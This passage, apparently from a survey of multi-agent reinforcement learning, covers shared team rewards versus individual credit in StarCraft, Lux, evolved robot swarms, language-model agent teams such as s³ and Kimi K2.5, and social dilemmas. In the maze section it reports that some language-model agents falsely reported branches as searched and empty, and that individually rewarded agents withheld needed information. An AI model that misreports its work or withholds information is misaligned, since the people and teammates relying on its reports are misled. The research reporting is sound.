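Anand and Qu instead make an agent's type a permanent part of its state, which they acknowledge only partly solves the problem. Adding the type also makes the table much larger. With three types of electricity user and five conditions for each, each user has 15 possible states instead of five, and the table for a sample of ten grows from about 10⁵ entries to about 10¹⁵, as large as the one that sampling was meant to avoid.

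## Training the whole population as one learner

Averaging over the other agents hides what each one is doing, such as whether one is holding a door. A policy that receives the whole map as an image can keep track of every agent. If the same network also chooses every agent's action, designers can train the group on a single score without working out a separate reward or value for each agent.

### An action for every cell

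*Grid-Wise Control for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Game AI* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller of this kind for battles in StarCraft II, where the number of units changes as they die. The network receives the map as a grid. Each cell contains numbers that describe the unit there, or zeros if the cell is empty. The network outputs a second grid, with a probability for each possible action in every cell. Each unit takes its action from the cell it occupies, and the algorithm ignores the empty cells.

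The network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same small filters to every patch of the map. All the units therefore share one policy. Because the network stacks many such layers, the action in one cell can depend on units some distance away. The probability of a joint action *a* on map *s* is the product of the probabilities in the occupied cells *g*:

π(a | s) = Π π_g(a_g | s)

The number of outputs therefore depends on the number of cells, not on the number of joint actions.

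Han and colleagues trained the network on one team reward, with one centralised critic. The designer no longer has to divide the reward among the units, but each unit's update still contains noise from the other units' actions. Parameter sharing reduces this noise.

In battles of five units against five, this controller won nearly every game against two scripted opponents. It also beat the best policies from four other learning methods. In the strongest of these methods, each unit acted separately but a central critic guided training, and the controller won 73% of its games against it. The other methods received the same map plus details of each unit's own status, so the controller didn't win by having more information.

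Han and colleagues then ran the controller in battles of 20 against 20 without further training, and it won every game against the same scripted opponents. The policy trained with a central critic won about half. With two kinds of unit in each army, the grid-wise controller won 71% to 79% of games at that size.

*Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) notes that the method takes a lot of computation on large maps, because the network computes actions for every empty cell and then discards them.

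### Lux

*Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) applied grid-wise control to much larger groups in Lux, a strategy game from a 2021 programming contest. Two teams each start with one worker and one city tile on a square map 12 to 32 cells wide. Workers gather wood, coal and uranium and carry them into a city, where they become fuel. A worker with a full load of 100 units can instead use it to build another city tile. City tiles can produce more workers or do research that gives the team access to better fuels.

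A game lasts 360 turns, and every 30 turns of day are followed by 10 of night. At night each city tile burns 23 units of fuel per turn, minus 5 for every friendly tile next to it. If a city runs out of fuel, the team loses all of that city's tiles at once. The team with more city tiles at the end wins.

Workers and city tiles both count as agents, and a team can have up to about 1,000 agents on the largest map. The policy takes the whole map as input, including the opponent's side. For each of the 1,024 cells, it outputs 40 numbers, one for each action of a worker, a cart or a city tile. Each of its 16 main layers extends the area that can affect a cell's output by two cells in every direction, so on a map of this size any worker's action can depend on any cell.

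### Three stages of reward

Chen and colleagues wanted to train on wins and losses, but expected that signal to be too rare at first. They therefore changed the reward in three stages:

1. *Dense rewards.* During the game, the policy earns 0.5 for each unit built, 0.01 for each research point and 0.0001 for each unit of fuel, as well as a reward for new city tiles.
2. *A scaled final score.* The policy earns nothing until the game ends. It then receives the square root of the difference between the two teams' numbers of city tiles, with a minus sign if it lost. Winning by 100 tiles earns 10, and winning by one earns 1.
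3. *Win or loss.* The policy earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Even in the first stage, the algorithm adds all the rewards into one total for the team. The designers chose which events to reward, but never had to decide which worker should receive the reward. The first stage used a discount factor of 0.99, which would reduce a win 360 turns away to less than 3% of its value, so they raised the factor to 1 for the other two stages.

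To find out which stages mattered, Chen and colleagues trained policies with different combinations and tested them against Toad Brigade, the team that had won the 2021 contest:

| Rewards used in training | Games won against Toad Brigade |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0% |
| Dense rewards only | About 50% |
| Dense rewards, then win or loss | About 70% |
| Dense rewards, then scaled final score | 85% |
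| All three stages | Above 90% |

A policy trained only on wins and losses learned hardly any basic skills. OpenAI Five's agents did learn from results alone, though slowly, so a group objective doesn't always fail. Lux's rules may make early learning harder. A lone city tile burns 230 units of fuel in its first night, which is more than two full loads of wood. Workers that move at random will probably lose their city before they can learn why it is useful.

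Dense rewards solved that problem, but the policy only reached an even record against Toad Brigade. The policy's workers tended to build more city tiles than they could fuel, and then lost whole cities at night. The first stage rewards building a tile and doesn't penalise losing one, which may have encouraged this.

*Gym-μRTS* (2021) found a similar gap between dense rewards and winning in a smaller strategy game. Training runs that earned almost the same dense rewards could have drastically different win-loss records. A grid-wise controller earned much more dense reward than a method that credited each unit separately, but won about as often. Dense rewards are still common in that game, and *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) says that learning often needs them to get started.

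In Lux, then, rewarding a large population only for the plain result of the game worked in the final stage of training but not at the start. The evidence comes only from the smallest maps, where both teams' cities have to fit into 144 cells, so the populations were far below 1,000 a side. The scaled score and the plain result both depend only on the final number of city tiles, and together they raised the win rate from about 50% to above 90%. The final stage contributed only a few percentage points of that gain.

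### From small maps to large ones

Chen and colleagues took a policy trained on 12-by-12 maps and ran it on 32-by-32 maps. The workers still gathered fuel and built cities in sensible places. After one to two million further games on the large maps, the policy won 90% of its games against Toad Brigade. A policy trained from scratch on large maps won only 20% after 1.6 million games. The first policy also benefited from its earlier training on small maps, but that training takes less time because the simulator runs 2.5 times faster and network updates are five times faster.

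The largest populations appeared on maps of 64 by 64 cells, where Chen and colleagues ran the policy without further training. In one game, one team had 1,069 city tiles and 1,059 mobile units, and the other had 779 tiles and 768 units. This demonstration showed that the policy could run a population of that size, but it didn't measure how well the policy played. On a 128-by-128 map, units could hardly cross the map before the game ended.

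### Strategies that no worker was rewarded for

Some of the policy's strategies make sense only for the team as a whole. Workers learned to stand in a diagonal row, which closes off part of the map to the opponent because workers can't move diagonally. They advanced or retreated together, and when one died, another nearby took its place. Chen and colleagues counted how often five or more workers formed such a row, and the number generally rose during training.

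The policy also learned to build city tiles in blocks. Four tiles in a square burn 52 units of fuel per turn at night, compared with 92 for four separate tiles. It learned to leave trees standing too, since wood grows back unless a worker removes all of it, and it sometimes collected more than five times the wood the map started with. A worker rewarded only for its own harvest would have little reason to leave wood for others. Towards the end of a game, when saving trees no longer helped, the policy cut them down and turned everything into city tiles.

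Chen and colleagues describe these strategies as collective intelligence that arises from individual decisions "without an explicit coordination mechanism". This is generous, because a single network receives the whole map as input and chooses every unit's action. The designers therefore provided a very good means of coordination, even though they did not program the strategies themselves.

### Against separately acting workers

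Chen and colleagues also trained a decentralised version with 16 hand-designed reward terms, in which each worker chose its own action. A worker earned 1 for building a city tile, lost 1 for dying, and received smaller amounts for gathering fuel and surviving the night. Workers also received rewards based on what happened to the city tiles, a tenth of their team's average reward, and 100 for winning the game. They learned the basic skills and some local cooperation, but the central policy beat them in 98 of 100 games.

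This result favours central control, but the cause is unclear because the two versions had different networks as well as different rewards, and the decentralised team's city tiles followed fixed rules instead of learning. A difference in information is a less likely explanation, since each decentralised worker also received the map and details of up to 160 workers and 160 city tiles on each side. The win rates against Toad Brigade don't identify the cause either, because Chen and colleagues based their architecture partly on Toad Brigade's policy.

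The successful Lux policy had full information and central control during both training and play. Robots with short-range sensors and unreliable radio links would have neither. No version of Lux tested whether workers that see only their surroundings could learn from wins and losses.

### Evolving one controller for a swarm

Evolutionary search also trains a group on a single score, but the robots can act on their own sensor readings. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate controllers and repeats these steps:

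1. It copies one candidate into every robot, lets the group work for a while and scores the result.
2. It does the same for the other candidates.
3. It creates the next generation by combining and randomly altering the candidates, with a preference for those that scored well.

The algorithm compares whole controllers, so it does not need to identify which robot or action produced a good score. But it learns very little from each trial, because the score reduces everything the robots did to one number.

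*Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015) used this method on a task inspired by leafcutter ants. Four simulated robots had to bring items from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. Robots climbed the slope at a tenth of their normal speed, but an item dropped on it slid down quickly by itself. The score was the number of items that reached the nest in 5,000 simulated seconds.

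The best plan is for two robots to stay at the top and drop items while the other two collect them at the bottom. Ferrante and colleagues programmed the roles by hand and tested every mix, and this one delivered the most items, 144 on average. A robot that drops items never brings one to the nest so, like the agent that holds the door, it would get no reward if each robot were rewarded for its own deliveries.

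Evolution had to build the controllers' rules from much simpler parts: moving towards or away from a light, wandering at random, and picking up and dropping items. All four robots in a group ran identical rules, and the score did not explicitly reward them for taking on different roles. In 13 of 22 runs, the robots still passed most items from one to another. The best evolved controller delivered 135 items, close to the hand-programmed result.

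The robots divided the work without fixed roles. With one evolved controller, most robots first went to the top of the slope and dropped items. As items piled up at the bottom, some robots moved down to collect them. A robot that found no items at the bottom continued up the slope, so the size of the pile controlled how many robots did each job.

The search took a lot of computation. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, with 100 groups per generation and three trials per group, for a total of 600,000 trials. The 22 runs together took about 13 million trials, or roughly 2,000 years of simulated time, and occupied 100 to 200 computers for three months. Nine runs still did not reach a division of labour in which robots passed on most items, and some of those got stuck with robots that each did the whole job alone.

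Ferrante and colleagues used only four robots to limit this burden. They then copied the eight best controllers into groups of 20 robots in a proportionally larger arena. These groups delivered 4.4 times as many items on average as the groups of four, compared with five times as many under perfect scaling.

Simpler controllers need a smaller search. *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) evolved a controller for pushing scattered objects together. It consists of six numbers, which set the speeds of a robot's two wheels when the robot faces an object, another robot or nothing. One run took 100,000 trials, each with two robots and lasting 100 seconds. The controller also worked with 50 simulated robots, and five real robots gathered 86.5% of 20 objects into one cluster within ten minutes.

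The same group found an even simpler controller that makes robots gather in one place. It has only four numbers, so the researchers could search a grid of possible settings instead of evolving it. *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* reports that the controller brought at least 1,000 simulated robots into a single cluster, and 98.6% of the robots in experiments with 40 real ones. Each robot sensed only whether another was straight ahead. A group score can therefore produce a controller for a thousand agents without central control or a full view of their surroundings, at least when the task is simple and the controller has very few settings. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only two robots, and *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (Steinberg and Solovey, 2025) disputes that robots this limited can always gather.

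### Writing the group's score

Evolutionary search removes individual rewards, but designers still have to define the group's score. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016) called this the main challenge in setting up their search. They evolved controllers in simulation and ran them on up to ten small boats in open water in Lisbon. When the task was to travel to a point, the score measured how much closer the boats were to it on average over the whole trial. To prevent collisions, the researchers multiplied the score by a safety factor, which fell from 1 to 0.1 as the smallest distance between any two boats fell from three metres to zero.

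Scores like this worked for four tasks: travelling to a point, spreading out, gathering, and patrolling an area. For a complete mission to measure water temperature, Duarte and colleagues found it hard to write one score that expressed everything they wanted. Instead, they ran the four evolved behaviours in a fixed order, each for a set length of time, so the boats never had to learn when to switch tasks.

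## Shared team rewards for swarms of language-model agents

The robots and boats in these experiments had small controllers, some with only a few adjustable parameters. A language model has millions or billions of parameters, and developers now run many copies of one model on a single task. Each copy is an agent that writes text, including commands to run tools, and reads the results. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI putting tens of thousands of agents to work on a proof concerning the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

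Developers usually decide in advance how copies of a language model will work together. They may have one agent divide up the task and merge the results, give each agent a role, or make the agents debate in rounds. Jha and colleagues point out that agents organised in this way often duplicate work, flood one another with updates and fail to resolve disagreements. They wanted to find out whether agents trained on a shared reward could learn to organise themselves.

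Language models can already follow instructions and write messages, so they don't start by acting at random. But they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a team may make thousands of small decisions before it receives a single reward.

### Identical agents without roles

In s³, a team is N copies of one model. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can write at most L tokens. One tool sends a message to a teammate or to the whole team, and another opens unread messages. Agents cannot see each other's reasoning, and they don't have to send or read messages. They all work at the same time, and the system notifies an agent when a message is waiting. Each agent gets a random name for every attempt, so the shared policy cannot learn that a particular name belongs to the leader.

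The whole team receives one reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance spent)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance receives 0.875, and one that succeeds using all of it receives 0.75. A team that fails receives 0 regardless of how many tokens it used, because penalizing failed teams for token use would have rewarded them for giving up early.

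Jha and colleagues based the reward on the team's best result rather than on a sum or an average. With a sum, a larger team would get a higher reward just for having more members. An average would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which they say encourages agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus.

### Comparing whole teams

The algorithm doesn't estimate what each agent contributed. Instead, eight teams attempt the same problem independently, and the algorithm calculates an *advantage* for each team *g*:

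A_g = (R_g − average reward of the eight teams) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

It then makes every token the team wrote more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This adapts GRPO, a common method that trains language models by comparing several answers to the same question.

Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, each with half its allowance, and the other six fail. The average reward is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.38, so the two successful teams have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If one agent in a successful team wrote only nonsense, its tokens get the same 1.7 as its teammates' tokens. Over many comparisons this undeserved credit mostly cancels out, provided nonsense is no more common in successful teams than in failed ones. The algorithm reinforces behaviour that is more common in successful teams.

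A difference reward would need an estimate of how the team would have done without the agent, while comparing teams needs only more attempts at the same problem. The comparison removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, because all eight teams face the same one, but it doesn't remove the noise from an agent's teammates. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that this noise is more serious in larger teams, and they trained only teams of four.

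If all eight teams fail, every advantage is zero and they learn nothing from the problem. If all eight succeed, their rewards differ only because of how many tokens they used. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges these small differences to the same scale as the difference between success and failure. Once most teams succeed, training therefore pushes them strongly towards using fewer tokens.

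### Combining private numbers

In the first task, each agent receives a number from 1 to 99, written in words, and the team has to list all the numbers in ascending order. The team succeeds if any agent submits the complete list. Sorting is easy, but no agent can succeed without hearing from every teammate.

Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, for 200 updates, using 256 teams per update. Before training, teams of four solved 1.6% of the test problems. At that rate, about four of the 256 teams would succeed, which was enough for the model to start learning. After training with the shared reward, teams solved 93%.

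Teams trained with individual rewards reached 13%. Their agents could still send messages, but each earned a reward only if its own list was correct. Jha and colleagues also trained a model to imitate everything successful teams did, without learning from failures, and it reached 35%. Successful teams also send unnecessary messages, which imitation copies.

At the start, about half of the teams had an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others messaged teammates individually. With the shared reward, agents switched to broadcasting their numbers, at first several times each. By the end, about 80% of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent. The messages became shorter, and the typical agent's reasoning before its first action fell from at least 700 words to 65. In most of the remaining failures, an agent had all the numbers but copied one incorrectly into its answer.

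Individual rewards had the opposite effect. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so the task is a social dilemma. The share of agents that read their messages before sending anything rose from about 20% to 48%, and many never sent their number at all. Late in training, silent agents were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, but a team with a silent agent succeeded about six percentage points less often. The algorithm further discouraged sharing by comparing each agent with the average of all 32 that attempted the same problem. Those 32 included the agent's three teammates, so helping a teammate succeed raised the average it was compared with.

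The agents don't seem to have reasoned their way to staying silent. In the individual-reward runs, silent agents planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned rewards in only 1%. Many read a teammate's message before sending their own number, and then became occupied with their inbox. All the agents received the same prompt, which described a shared reward with no bonus for being right individually. The individual-reward agents learned to stay silent even though this description was the opposite of how the algorithm rewarded them.

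### Searching a maze

In the second task, each agent explores its own copy of the same maze, a tree of 391 rooms with 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit. The team succeeds as soon as any agent reaches it. A complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent can make within its 8,192 tokens. All the agents see the doors in the same order, so without messages they tend to search the same branches.

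For this task, Jha and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B and first trained it on demonstrations by four scripted explorers. The explorers announced which branch they were about to search and reported branches that they had finished. Reinforcement learning then continued on larger mazes. The table gives success rates for groups of four on mazes that they had not seen in training:

| Training after the demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | After |
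|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Messages helped teams because agents used them to divide the search. Teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door at the first junction, while teams with messages did about equally well wherever it was. But some agents reported branches as empty without fully searching them. When an agent read a false report about the branch containing the exit, its team succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

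Individual rewards worked as well as shared ones here. Jha and colleagues say this is because any agent can reach the exit by itself, and its teammates' reports help it do so. That explains why an agent benefits from reading messages, but not why it would keep sending them. The episode ends when one agent reaches the exit, and only that agent earns the individual reward, so an agent that reports an empty branch helps its competitors.

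The demonstrations probably explain part of this result. Both kinds of team started from the same policy, which already announced branches and reported dead ends, and the messages hardly changed during reinforcement learning. The result therefore doesn't show that individual rewards could have taught agents to share what they found.

Without demonstrations, the shared reward raised the success rate only from 2.6% to 13.5%. Groups of four agents trained alone reached 15.1%, so sharing the reward was not the main difficulty. In both cases, the agents rarely found the exit, so they had few successes to learn from.

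The designers also gave the agents advice in the prompts. In the numbers task, they told agents to share their number and included an example broadcast with the number forty-two. The example influenced what the agents wrote; when agents misstated their own number, they wrote "forty-two" a quarter of the time. In the maze task, the designers suggested that agents tell their partners which part of the maze they were searching. In s³, the designers put much of their knowledge about how to cooperate into the prompts and demonstrations, though they did not assign roles or reward particular messages.

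### Four agents in training, sixteen in testing

Jha and colleagues tested the trained policies in groups of up to 16 without further training. In the numbers task, they compared teams trained on shared and individual rewards. In the maze, they compared communicating teams with the same number of agents trained alone. The table gives the lead of s³ in percentage points:

| Agents | Numbers task: lead over individual rewards | Maze: lead over agents trained alone |
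|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.7 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 84.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 17.7 | −1.6 |
| 16 | All methods struggled | 0.0 |

In the maze, communicating agents lose their lead as the group grows because independent search also improves with more agents. If each agent finds the exit with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of N agents finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 0.4, this is 87% for four agents and above 99.9% for 16, so with 16 agents messages can add almost nothing. The main benefit of messages was reducing the number of agents needed. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six trained alone.

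In the numbers task, each additional agent is another one that everybody has to hear from. Suppose a number gets from one agent to another, correctly sent, read and recorded, with probability *q*. A given agent then has all the numbers with probability q^(N−1), if the transfers are independent. Any of the N agents could be the one that submits the list, so the team's chance of success is at most

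N × q^(N−1)

and never more than 1. With q = 0.7, the formula gives 1.37 for four agents, which is no restriction at all. It allows at most 66% for eight agents, 24% for 12 and 8% for 16. For a particular agent in a team of 16 to have all the numbers nine times out of ten, each transfer would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time.

Larger teams may also make each transfer less reliable. If every agent broadcasts once, each agent receives 3 messages in a team of four and 15 in a team of 16, but its token allowance stays the same. The agents also have to learn a rule that works for any team size, such as waiting until they have heard from everyone.

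Jha and colleagues tested small models on only two tasks and trained each version once. Their averages come from six tests of the same trained policy, so the error margins don't show how much a second training run might differ. This matters little for the gap between 93% and 13%, but more for the maze. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the lead of 9.4 points with four agents was no longer statistically significant, although the lead with six agents still was.

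### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, chose a more centralised design for its Kimi K2.5 model. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an *orchestrator*, an agent that starts sub-agents and divides a task among them. Reinforcement learning trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their answers as observations, like the results of a web search.

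The developers chose this design to avoid unstable training and the credit assignment problem, which doesn't arise between sub-agents that don't learn. However, training the orchestrator cannot make the sub-agents any better at their work.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + result of the whole task

Without the first part, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself and never learns that delegating helps. But with that part alone, it could start many sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. During training, the developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the result of the task is rewarded. Training for the Lux policy changed similarly, from rewarding useful events to rewarding wins.

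The developers also limit the time a swarm can take, measured in *critical steps*. At each stage, they count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the sub-agent that takes longest. If the orchestrator uses one step to start ten sub-agents that work for 20 steps each, the swarm takes 201 steps in total but 21 critical steps. If one of those sub-agents had 180 steps of work, the swarm would take 181 critical steps. The orchestrator therefore gains little from starting more sub-agents unless it divides the work well.

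The swarm did better than a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The swarm also reached the same quality on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of using more agents. Part of the gain on BrowseComp comes from dividing a long search into pieces that fit into each agent's limited memory. A single agent that discarded its history scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm.

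Running many sub-agents at once doesn't guarantee a large saving in time. In tests of several models as orchestrators, *SwarmBench* (2026) found that K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at once on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer, but saved at least as much time by running them in parallel.

### A collective reward with a chief executive

Avalon-M1 combines a designed organisation with a collective reward. According to Jha and colleagues, who compare it with their own system, one agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, write their roles and fire them. The underlying model has 120 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the model s³ used for the numbers task. As in s³, all the agents in an organisation learn from one collective advantage.

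The rewards differ in how they treat team size. Avalon-M1 adds up rewards over all its agents and penalises an organisation that hires fewer agents than its budget allows. This rewards hiring directly, whereas in s³ an extra agent raises the reward only if it makes the team more likely to succeed or leads the team to spend a smaller share of its allowance.

Jha and colleagues also question how much of Avalon-M1's improvement came from cooperation. Its agents can read everything a teammate has written, so one agent could in effect do the work of several. With the same number of tokens, a single agent that thought for longer achieved about three fifths of the gain. The developers didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, or separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the examples the model learned from beforehand. Avalon-M1 therefore shows that developers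 can train a much larger model with a collective reward, but it provides less evidence than s³ about what that reward adds.

### The argument for finer credit

Zhang (2026) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that a single team reward becomes too weak a signal when the algorithm spreads it over every decision. An *orchestration trace* records everything that happens in a team, including which agents started others, who sent which message, what tools they used and how they combined the results. As the trace gets longer, each decision has less influence on the final reward, and its effect becomes harder to distinguish from noise.

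In Zhang's example, a critic points out that a plan will not work, and that one message turns a failing 1,500-step attempt into a success. If credit is divided equally, the message gets no more than a routine remark does. Assigning credit for a decision to start a sub-agent is harder still, because the trace doesn't show what would have happened without the sub-agent. Finding out requires other attempts in which the agent chose differently in the same situation, or a model that predicts the results of such attempts.

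These arguments are informal, and Zhang does not derive how quickly the signal weakens. The survey's main experimental evidence is Dr. MAS, a study in which training became unstable when researchers applied unadjusted GRPO to multi-agent systems. They addressed this by normalising advantages separately for each agent. Zhang also notes a pattern that points the other way, in which methods with many additional rewards typically have smaller reported improvements over their own baselines than methods with few. The studies used different tasks and baselines, so Zhang treats this only as a hypothesis.

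The survey appeared in May 2026, before s³. The s³ results show that equal credit can work even when every token receives the same advantage, at least in a small team with a simple task. In the numbers task, all four agents have to learn the same behaviour, broadcasting their number once and waiting for the others. They share a policy, so every attempt provides evidence about that behaviour. By the end of training, each agent took only about three turns.

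The maze is closer to the case that worries Zhang. Teams averaged more than 450 moves per attempt, and reinforcement learning with the shared reward raised their success rate by only 4.7 percentage points. But they succeeded 85% of the time before that training, so they had little room to improve. Jha and colleagues did not test a reward based on each agent's contribution in either task, so it is unclear whether one would have worked better.

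### Rewarding information and contributions

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) more directly compares two reward schemes, using the same training procedure for both. Its method, CoSIR, rewards agents for individual statements and requests for information, and for the choices and calculations in their private answers. The alternative, Outcome-RL, rewards only the team's final result.

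The researchers then tested the trained models on seven collaboration tasks not used in training. CoSIR generally did better than Outcome-RL, though the two tied on one task with one of the models, and Outcome-RL won on another task with a different model. These results support Zhang's argument that more detailed rewards help, but the designers had to decide which statements to reward and find a way to check them. Such rewards are easier to define when agents exchange facts with known answers than when they discuss an open-ended plan.

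*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares a team reward with individual success and with *Shapley credit*, which divides the team's score according to each member's contribution. An agent's Shapley credit is the amount the score rises when that agent joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose agents A and B report the same correct finding, worth 1 point, and agent C makes a wrong claim that subtracts half a point. The team's score is 0.5.

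| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own success | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Team reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shapley credit | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The team reward gives C as much as it gives A or B. The difference reward gives A and B nothing, because the team would still have the finding if either one were removed. With Shapley credit, whichever of the two joins first adds 1 point and the other adds nothing, so each gets half a point on average. The Shapley credits also add up to the team's score.

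In this example, Shapley credit is easy to calculate because the score is a sum of separate claims. In general, an exact calculation needs the score of every subset of the team. Four agents have 16 subsets, while a hundred have about 10³⁰, so large teams would need a simple score or an estimate based on a sample of subsets.

*Compositional RL* (2026) trains only one member of a team, alongside other language models that do not learn, so it does not need to divide the reward. The trained model's reward is the raw result of the collaboration, which the algorithm compares across several attempts at the same problem. Because the partners follow the same policies in every attempt, on average the differences in the result reflect what the trained model did. The method resembles K2.5's training with frozen sub-agents, except that the model learns to be a good partner instead of a manager.

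### Swarms of a hundred or more

Kimi says K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls in one task, and gives figures of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. These figures describe the finished systems. In the published training method for K2.5, only the orchestrator learns, however many sub-agents it starts.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from training a hundred or more language-model agents together on a shared reward. The amount of computation required is one obstacle. In the numbers task, 256 teams of four could write up to 8.4 million tokens per update before giving their final answers. With a hundred agents per team and the same allowance for each agent, the limit would be about 210 million tokens. A noisier training signal would also require more teams per update, and therefore more computation.

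Training a small team and then adding agents avoids both problems, but in the numbers task this stopped working long before the team reached a hundred agents. Even if each message got through 95% of the time, the bound for a team of 100 would be 100 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 62%, and a particular agent would have all the numbers less than 1% of the time. Agents could each handle fewer messages by forming small groups that combine their numbers and pass on the result. The rules of s³ allow this, but a team of four has little reason to learn it, because each agent hears from only three others.

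## What a group objective changes in cooperative behaviour

In s³'s numbers task, many agents with individual rewards learned to stay silent even though their teammates needed their numbers. Experiments in other games also suggest that a shared reward can teach agents to do work that benefits only others. But agents that help their own group may still cooperate badly with strangers or work against outsiders.

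### Giving up reward and dividing the work

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in nine social dilemmas. They used the same algorithm with individual rewards, a shared reward and mixtures of the two. In Clean Up, for example, agents earn reward for eating apples, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns no reward. The table gives the returns in five of the games. In the half-shared column, another agent's reward counts half as much as an agent's own.

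| Game | What cooperation requires | Individual | Half-shared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Cleaning the river while others eat | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward only the other agents | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Harvest: Open | Leaving some apples so that more can grow | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which makes them more valuable | 105 | 299 | 505 |
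| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 741 | 726 |

The agents' behaviour changed along with their returns. With individual rewards, they cleaned about 9 river tiles on average and ate about 4 of the mushrooms that reward only others. With the shared reward, they cleaned 110 tiles and ate 20 of these mushrooms. In Gift Refinement, agents with individual rewards gave almost nothing away.

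In Clean Up, however, the half-shared reward did nearly twice as well as the fully shared one. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a similar result with six agents in the same kind of game. Agents with individual rewards did worst. When all six shared their rewards equally, four typically cleaned and two picked apples, for an average reward of 230.3. When each agent's reward was 20% its own and 80% the group average, two cleaned and four picked apples, and the average rose to 305.5.

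Agents took unequal roles under both reward schemes, but full sharing produced too many cleaners. Under full sharing, an agent gets about 0.17 points for every apple, whoever eats it. With the 20% mixture, it gets about 0.33 points for an apple it eats itself and 0.13 for one that another agent eats. The mixture doubles the reward for eating an apple, while a cleaner still benefits from the apples that others eat.

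Sharing within a smaller team also helped. When Radke and colleagues divided the six agents into three pairs, and each agent's reward was 80% its pair's average and 20% its own, the population earned 30% more than with full sharing. In two of the pairs, one agent became a cleaner and the other a picker. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) reports that team reward in this game was highest with two or four agents and tended to fall in larger teams. In a team of four, the two cleaners worked on different halves of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but they divided the river less clearly.

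Specialisation can also be a sign of poor training. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes agents that, under a shared reward, do the work that benefits others regardless of who else is in the group. The paper treats this as a failure to generalise, since an agent that always cleans, without checking whether others are cleaning, will take the wrong role in many groups.

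### Cooperating with strangers

Agents that train together can come to rely on conventions that nobody else knows. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, demonstrated this problem using two language models that controlled cars. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

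*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first. Researchers usually test it by pairing agents that learned separately with the same algorithm, from different random starting points. In *ad hoc teamwork*, the partner may have learned with a different algorithm or be a person.

Self-play prepares agents poorly for either test in a cooperative game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. A cooperative game can have many equally good but incompatible solutions, and once two agents have found one, neither has a reason to try the others.

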